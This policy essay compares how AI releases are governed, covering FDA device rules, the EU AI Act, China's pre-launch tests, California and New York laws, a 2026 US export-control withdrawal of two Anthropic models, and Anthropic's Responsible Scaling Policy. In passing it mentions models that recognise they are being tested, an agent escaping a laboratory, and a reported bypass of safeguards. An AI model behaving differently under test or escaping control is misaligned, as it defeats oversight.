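| Anthropic's own policy | The company's analysis of the risks | A risk report every three to six months | The company | Whatever the company decides |

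### How American medicine does it

To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company must convince the FDA that it is safe and that it works. The company usually runs three rounds of trials, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with perhaps 3,000 patients. Even if none of those 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect one user in 1,000, by the rule of three. So after approval, the company must also report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them, and the FDA can demand new warnings or withdraw its approval.

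The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks among patients who took it than among patients on an older painkiller, but Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that the older drug might be protecting people's hearts. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in September 2004, after another trial had settled the question. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA's approval process was already one of the world's strictest, but it had not been enough by itself, and in 2007 Congress gave the agency more power to order studies and warnings after approval.

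Most AI medical devices go through an easier review, in which the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This seldom requires a clinical trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. A recall may only mean that the maker corrects a device in place, for example with a software update. The most common cause of the recalls was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and 43% of them came within a year of authorisation.

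Some of the other 94% may also be faulty, because a hospital may not notice that a program misses one tumour in fifty. But the early recalls suggest that many of the faults in recalled devices were common enough for a trial to find. The study also found that most recalls were of devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

In the United States, the FDA can also approve changes to a medical device in advance. Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans and wants to retrain it every few months. Its application can include a *predetermined change control plan* with three parts: the changes it expects to make, the method it will use to make and test each one, and an assessment of what could go wrong. The plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans.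 Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can release each update that passes this test without applying again. It would need a new application to use the software on children if the plan didn't cover them.

Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. They address much of Brusseau's complaint that fixed rules can't keep up with a changing tool, because the FDA approves a procedure for changing the product as well as the product itself. They also keep the burden of proof on the maker, who must meet a standard that is set before anyone knows the result.

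### Why a chatbot is not a stroke detector

The FDA can set that standard because the software has one purpose, so reviewers know which patients it is for, what counts as a mistake and roughly how much harm each mistake does. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. It can write poems, repair software and answer questions about medicines, so a regulator who wanted evidence on every use would never finish collecting it. A chatbot that its maker doesn't offer as a medical product will usually fall outside medical device rules, even though many people ask it about their symptoms.

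Medicine also moves more slowly than AI. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new medicine in about ten months, while OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with a newer version in less than three. Anthropic (2026) ran into this mismatch when it supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

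And a pill doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial, whereas some models now recognise that they are being tested.

A regulator could still borrow the idea of a plan for changes by agreeing with a developer on tests that every update must pass, including one for flattery, and on what happens if an update fails. But the tests would have to cover particular dangers, such as help with weapons, rather than particular uses. European law uses both approaches, one for systems with a defined use and the other for general-purpose models.

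### The EU's gate for high-risk systems

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as sorting job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit, or if it is a safety component of certain products. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the developer does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. Outside assessors check some biometric systems, as well as products like medical devices that already need an outside check.

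A developer who significantly changes the system has to repeat the assessment. But if the system keeps learning, changes the developer described in the original assessment don't require a new one. This is the Act's version of the American plan for changes.

The duties after release begin with a monitoring plan, which the developer has to write before release because it forms part of the technical documents. If the system then causes a serious incident, the developer must tell the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text of the reporting rule, sets these limits, counted from when the developer or the organisation using the system learns of the incident:

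| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The developer can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate and correct the fault. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. The developer must also inform the authority before any investigation that changes the system in a way that could hide the cause. This is sensible because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence, but somebody has to decide quickly. These limits concern reporting, and a fault as common as Grok's could do most of its damage within two days.

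Hardly any of these rules apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI. For uses such as hiring and credit, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

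The law firm Cooley explains that the delay happened because the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to prove that they met benchmarks nobody had finished writing. Approval before release requires such standards, and agreeing on them for AI takes years.

The transition also gives companies a reason to release early. If a company starts selling a high-risk system before the new date, the requirements will apply only if the company later makes significant changes to the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A developer with a mediocre hiring program therefore has a reason to start selling it in November 2027 and then avoid significant changes to its design. This is especially bad for safety, because the program avoids the check before release and its developer has a reason not to make major improvements.

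### One ban that covers both periods

The same regulation did tighten one rule. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned the sale of AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers apps built to undress people. It also covers a system with another purpose if anyone can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical modification, and if the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

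A developer can therefore break the law by releasing the system without safeguards, or by releasing it with reasonable ones and then ignoring reports that people have bypassed them. Under this rule, xAI would have had to prepare Grok for requests to undress people before letting it edit photographs. It would also have had to stop Grok from producing the leotard pictures afterwards if they exposed enough to fall under the ban. The ban has no exemption for systems already on sale.

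How far the rule applies to models with open weights is unclear. The regulation's preamble says that corrections need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. Somebody who retrains a downloaded model to make such pictures has probably modified it significantly, so the original developer may not be responsible. The developer is more likely to be held responsible if users can remove the filter by changing one line of code, as they could with Stable Diffusion.

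### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, attack them to find faults, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

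No official has to approve the model before release. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies that sign its chapter on safety agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. The AI Office can question the report, but the company doesn't have to wait for its response before releasing the model. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can require the developer to restrict or recall it.

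The July regulation also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. That covers ChatGPT, and Grok on X. Officials can enter offices, copy records and order a company to give them access to a system. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so, or nearly $7 million a day for a firm with yearly sales of $50 billion. These powers are strong, but most are useful only once somebody suspects a problem.

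### China's question bank

China puts more weight on the period before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

A 2024 technical standard specifies the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Other countries could usefully copy this limit on refusals, since a developer can make any chatbot look safe by having it refuse everything.

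A pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, so the test can catch only common faults. The company therefore also has duties after launch. It must handle complaints, stop any illegal output it finds, retrain the model to prevent more, and report to the regulator. A draft of the rules gave companies three months to retrain, but the final version dropped that limit.

China's list of risks starts with threats to the political system, so a service can be denied approval for producing content that would be lawful elsewhere. China's experience shows that a country can require approval before launch and still have a large AI industry, but it is much weaker evidence about whether approval makes users safer. The rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

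### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which makes SB 53 one of the few laws that deal with harm before release.

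New York's legislature went further in June 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to model it on California's law and drop the ban on unsafe releases. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

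Both states mainly ask companies to say what they will do, to do it, and to admit it when something goes wrong. This costs much less than a licensing authority and gives objectors some of the evidence they would need. But because neither state decides whether a model is safe enough, a company can follow a weak policy without breaking any rule.

The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger. Tech Policy Press points out that a company can keep a training run just below the limit, that more efficient methods get more ability from the same computing power, and that cheap further training can change what a model can do. It recommends using computing power only to choose which models to examine, then testing those models for dangerous abilities and considering how the developer plans to release them.

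### The Mythos and Fable withdrawal

The US government has tested models before release since 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI began giving early versions to a centre in the Commerce Department. To build on this, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 calling for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order describes the framework as voluntary and explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The president couldn't have made licences compulsory without a basis in an act of Congress.

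On 12 June, very soon after the order, the government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. It directed Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including, according to Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no method of telling foreigners from Americans that it trusted enough to comply with the directive, so it switched both models off for everyone, as AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* recounts. Customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

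There is a reasonable case for the government's action. Loveless, an export lawyer, notes that export controls have always covered software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. If officials believed that foreign attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to break into computers, they had grounds to act quickly.

But they didn't show their evidence. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards, and there was no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The article calls this the worst kind of licensing because it came after release and nobody could have predicted it. The government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether safety was the real reason. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think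 tank, argues that any such chokepoint will eventually become a political tool.

The episode fits Brusseau's argument in one way, because the government stopped a system without publicly justifying the decision. It also shows a drawback of his default that he doesn't discuss. A company that may release a model until somebody objects can't be sure the objection won't come a week later, when customers already depend on the product. A developer that has passed a published test can at least cite the result. For Anthropic's customers, an argument with officials in May would have been far less disruptive than a shutdown in June.

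American constitutional law may eventually give Brusseau some of what he wants, though because of distrust of censors rather than the value of innovation. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state that wants to stop a film before anyone sees it must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Courts haven't settled whether publishing a model counts as speech. If they decide it does, a licensing law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a similar burden on the government.

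### Voluntary in name

Two weeks after the Fable directive, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. In early August the government reportedly finished its framework but kept it secret. By early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework.

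The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. No law makes a company submit its model, but every company has seen the government take a rival's best products off the market overnight, so an executive would be unwise to treat an official request as optional.

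Trump's AI framework is a licensing system that lacks most of the features that make licensing tolerable. An applicant to the FDA knows what evidence to bring, gets a decision with reasons and can challenge it in court. The framework's standard is secret, so AI companies can't plan their tests around it and the public can't tell whether a model that went through the process is any safer. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It relies on cooperation from developers, which Chinese laboratories were unlikely to offer. The omission is a large gap because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

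On 29 September companies signed a further set of commitments with the president, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for companies' internal controls. The accord is voluntary too, but it covers how a company runs itself all year, not just the weeks before a launch.

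### Release rules that companies write for themselves

Because there is so little binding law, companies still decide most releases under their own policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, and to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

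On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the old promises into two parts. The first lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

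Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. Both involve a *highly capable* model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

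These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Competition also makes it hardest for a company to hold back in that situation, so a firm rule would matter most there.

### Anthropic's reasons

The company gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its limits had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, some safeguards that the old policy would have required might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The RAND Corporation had found that protecting a model from the most capable governments' hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need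 help from security agencies.

The new policy also argues that if one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, those others will set the pace of development and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research.

This argument depends on how many customers would move to a rival if a careful company withdrew. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that two companies each have half the customers. The careful company's model adds 2 units of risk and the careless company's adds 6, for a total of 8. If the careful company withdraws and all its customers go to the rival, the rival's risk doubles and the total rises to 12. If only a fifth of them go, the total falls to 7.2. On these figures, withdrawing reduces total risk if fewer than a third of the careful company's customers move.

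The argument is plausible for misuse by customers, who can often find another chatbot. It is weaker for a model that might break into other people's computers during training, because that danger doesn't move to a rival when a company stops. Every company can also make the same argument about all the others. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change publicly and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

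### What a movable gate is worth

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the company's risk analysis is good enough and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead rests largely on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. The same two officials propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

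A pre-release requirement like this can still change what a company does. Anthropic says that its old policy led it to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it began using those filters in May 2025. A standard that must be met before launch also gives safety staff an argument they would not have if the company had only made a general promise to be careful.

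But that same month, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with those filters, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it announced that it had activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. The change may have been right, since defending against one's own expert staff is extremely hard, but meeting a standard is little reassurance if the company can loosen it the week before.

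Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and not every change has loosened it. In April 2026 the company gave the trust power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. By July, the policy included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover. That statement sounds reassuring, but it would be very hard to break because it commits the company only to considering a pause.

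Much of the new policy relies on publicity instead of obligation. Anthropic publishes goals, calls them "not hard commitments" and grades itself on them. This has worked at least once, when Anthropic set out to build a method of attacking its own biological-weapons filters that outperformed the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. However, a company will find it harder to meet goals that delay its product than goals that improve it.

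California's law makes release conditions somewhat more useful when developers can change them. A large developer that makes an important change to its safety policy must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine it for breaking its current policy. However, Anthropic deals with such laws in a separate document, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not break the law.

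Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic put back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it might wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. No rule forced it to do this. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had also paused some releases because its filters against misuse weren't good enough for more capable models. Amodei called such delays costly, though Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

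The delay is evidence that a company can stop without being forced to, but it doesn't show that the company would stop again with a rival about to overtake it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) doesn't ask anyone to rely on that. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and auditors inside the companies, and that limits how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. He would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

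OpenAI has also said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies can say this partly because no such law is about to pass, but one would also expect it from a firm that would accept a limit if its rivals had to. Amodei suggested that Congress let a federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted. To avoid another Fable, the law would have to specify what evidence the centre needs, how soon it must publish its reasons, and who can overrule it.
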